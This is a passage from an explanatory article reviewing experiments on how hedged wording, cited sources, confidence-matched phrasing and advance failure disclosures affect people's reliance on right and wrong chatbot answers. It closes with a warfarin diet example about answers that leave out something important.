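Within the first-person group, an expression of doubt reduced agreement with right answers by 3 percentage points and with wrong answers by 8. Within the impersonal group, the reductions were 12 and 15 points. If rejecting a right answer is as serious as accepting a wrong one, these estimates imply that a first-person doubt is worth adding only when an answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right. For an impersonal doubt, the limit is about 57%. Adding doubts at random would therefore do more harm than good in a system that is right 90% of the time, but they could help if they appeared only on the answers least likely to be right. The estimates are too imprecise to treat these limits as exact.

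If expressions of doubt are unrelated to accuracy, their benefit probably comes from making people check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. Some wrote that they had turned to Google or the links under the answer because the AI was uncertain. This suggests that general warnings don't fail simply because they are warnings. Doubt expressed in the first words of an answer is harder to miss than a line at the bottom of the screen, and it stands out more if other answers don't express any. Kim and colleagues didn't test a group that saw doubt expressed in every answer, which would have shown how much this contrast matters.

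The wording also affected how people explained the AI's uncertainty. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought the question was hard or the available information was conflicting or unreliable. Readers can therefore take "It's not clear" as a statement about medicine, and those who do may see less reason to consult another source. A few participants suspected that the system was protecting itself from blame.

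Even when the AI expressed doubt about its answers, people with AI did no better than people without it, who got 74% of the questions right. Nearly all of the people without AI had searched the internet. An AI that was right more than half the time would have compared better with internet search.

### Sources and contradictions

A company can also give readers a way to check an answer without saying whether it is doubtful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people and a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. People could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves.

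| What came with Theta's answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

In the first row, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, which is what a good targeted warning should do. The rise for right answers wasn't significant by itself, but the difference between the effects of sources on right and wrong answers was (p = 0.002).

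However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. More careful participants may have been more likely to open links, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference. Even the people who opened a link usually gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. Real chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims, and such an answer would seem just as well supported to a reader who never opens the links.

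Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People followed the wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and concerned only three questions, so something else about those questions could have contributed to the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them, which would show readers exactly what to doubt. Most people evidently need this help, since they usually followed the wrong answer despite the contradiction.

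### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Warnings would be more useful if they appeared on the answers most likely to be wrong. One way to identify those answers is to use the probability a language model assigns to each answer it could give. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared these probabilities with people's confidence in the answers. In two experiments, 301 people each read answers to 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

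The first measure is how far confidence differs from accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers of which 60% are right, that group's error is 30 points. The second measure is discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

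Some people read the models' ordinary explanations, while others read versions that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The matched columns below include only cases where the opening phrase matched the model's confidence.

| Model | Error: model | Error: people, ordinary wording | Error: people, matched wording | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: people, ordinary wording | Discrimination: people, matched wording |
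|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10 points | 26 points | 15 points | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2 | 15 points | 29 points | 23 points | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14 points | 17 points | 11 points | 78% | 59% | 69% |

With ordinary explanations, people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, though the models' own probabilities distinguished them fairly well. Wording matched to those probabilities gave readers a good part of that information and reduced the calibration error by 6 to 11 points.

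However, no participant used a system whose wording always matched the model's probability. Everyone in the second experiment saw all three levels of confidence regardless of that probability, and the researchers afterwards selected the cases where the two matched. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average calibration error over all the cut-offs they tried was 20 points, which is better than 26 but worse than 15. People using a consistently matched system might learn to trust the wording more, or might stop noticing it.

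Matched wording helped people judge a model's answers, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to choose a better one. When they rejected a model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people could search the internet, and first-person doubts did improve their accuracy. A targeted warning may therefore need to come with some way of finding a better answer.

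### Telling people in advance where a system fails

A company could also describe a known type of failure before people start using a system. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, with 418 people in the UK and an AI that classifies skin lesions. Every participant judged 15 predictions, each shown with a melanoma likelihood score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction.

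Before the task, one group received only basic information. Three other groups also saw two example predictions, either both confident, both unconfident or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the prediction.

Disclosing this weakness didn't lower trust. On a scale from 0 to 100, the fifth group rated both its trust in individual predictions and their accuracy about 6 points higher than the group with basic information did. The disclosure may not have caused this difference, because the fifth group had also seen examples, and its ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the group that saw the same kind of examples without the disclosure. As in Henestrosa and Kimmerle's third experiment, people may have responded to receiving more information, regardless of its content.

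Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others, so what people experienced varied separately from what they were told. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases influenced people more than the briefing did. The evidence for this is mixed. The set of cases explained 6% to 7% of the variation in people's ratings of individual predictions, only slightly more than the further 5% explained by the briefing. The set explained about 31% to 33% of the variation in the distance between the ratings and the AI's real performance. But the AI's performance differed from set to set, so that distance would vary between sets even if everyone rated every prediction at 70.

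People's ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. That isn't surprising, because nobody told them which predictions were right. Most chatbot users are in a similar position when they ask about something they don't know, so experience alone may not teach them when to doubt an answer.

The disclosure about photographs was also difficult to apply because participants couldn't retake a picture or tell which predictions would change if it were slightly brighter. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that descriptions of a system's behaviour should be actionable, simple and limited to the groups of cases that matter most. An actionable description helps people decide whether to rely on the AI and, if it is wrong, what to do instead. "This chatbot often invents court cases, so look up each one in a legal database" would meet that standard,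 unlike "can make mistakes". Someone who knows the system has to discover the pattern of errors first, but the system doesn't have to detect each error as it occurs.

### Answers without a warning

Warnings on individual answers depend on the system identifying its own likely errors, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that this is partly possible. On a broader sample of 5,000 trivia questions, GPT-4o mini's probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 85% of the time. The models tested are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Any system that uses its own confidence to decide when to warn will still miss the errors it makes with high confidence.

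Readers might then trust those errors more because they have no warning, as in the implied truth effect. The medical experiment gives only slight evidence about this. People followed wrong answers that contained no expression of doubt no more often than the group that saw only plain answers (56% and 67%, compared with 67%). They followed right answers of this kind slightly more often. But the expressions of doubt were placed at random and there were only eight questions, so participants could not learn that an answer without one was usually safe. Users of a system with good warnings would learn this, and the few errors without a warning could then do more damage.

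These warnings all concern accuracy, not how the system selected its content or what it left out. Some features that make an answer convincing may also discourage readers from asking about either. When Theta answered correctly without giving sources, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People may also assume a long answer is complete, though neither experiment tested this.

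For the man on warfarin, a well-calibrated chatbot would not mark kale, spinach or broccoli as uncertain. If he had learned to rely on its warnings, he might be even less likely to wonder about other foods. Links would help only if he opened one that mentioned natto. To warn him that the list was incomplete, the chatbot would have to estimate the chance that it had omitted something important, separately from its confidence in the three foods it named.
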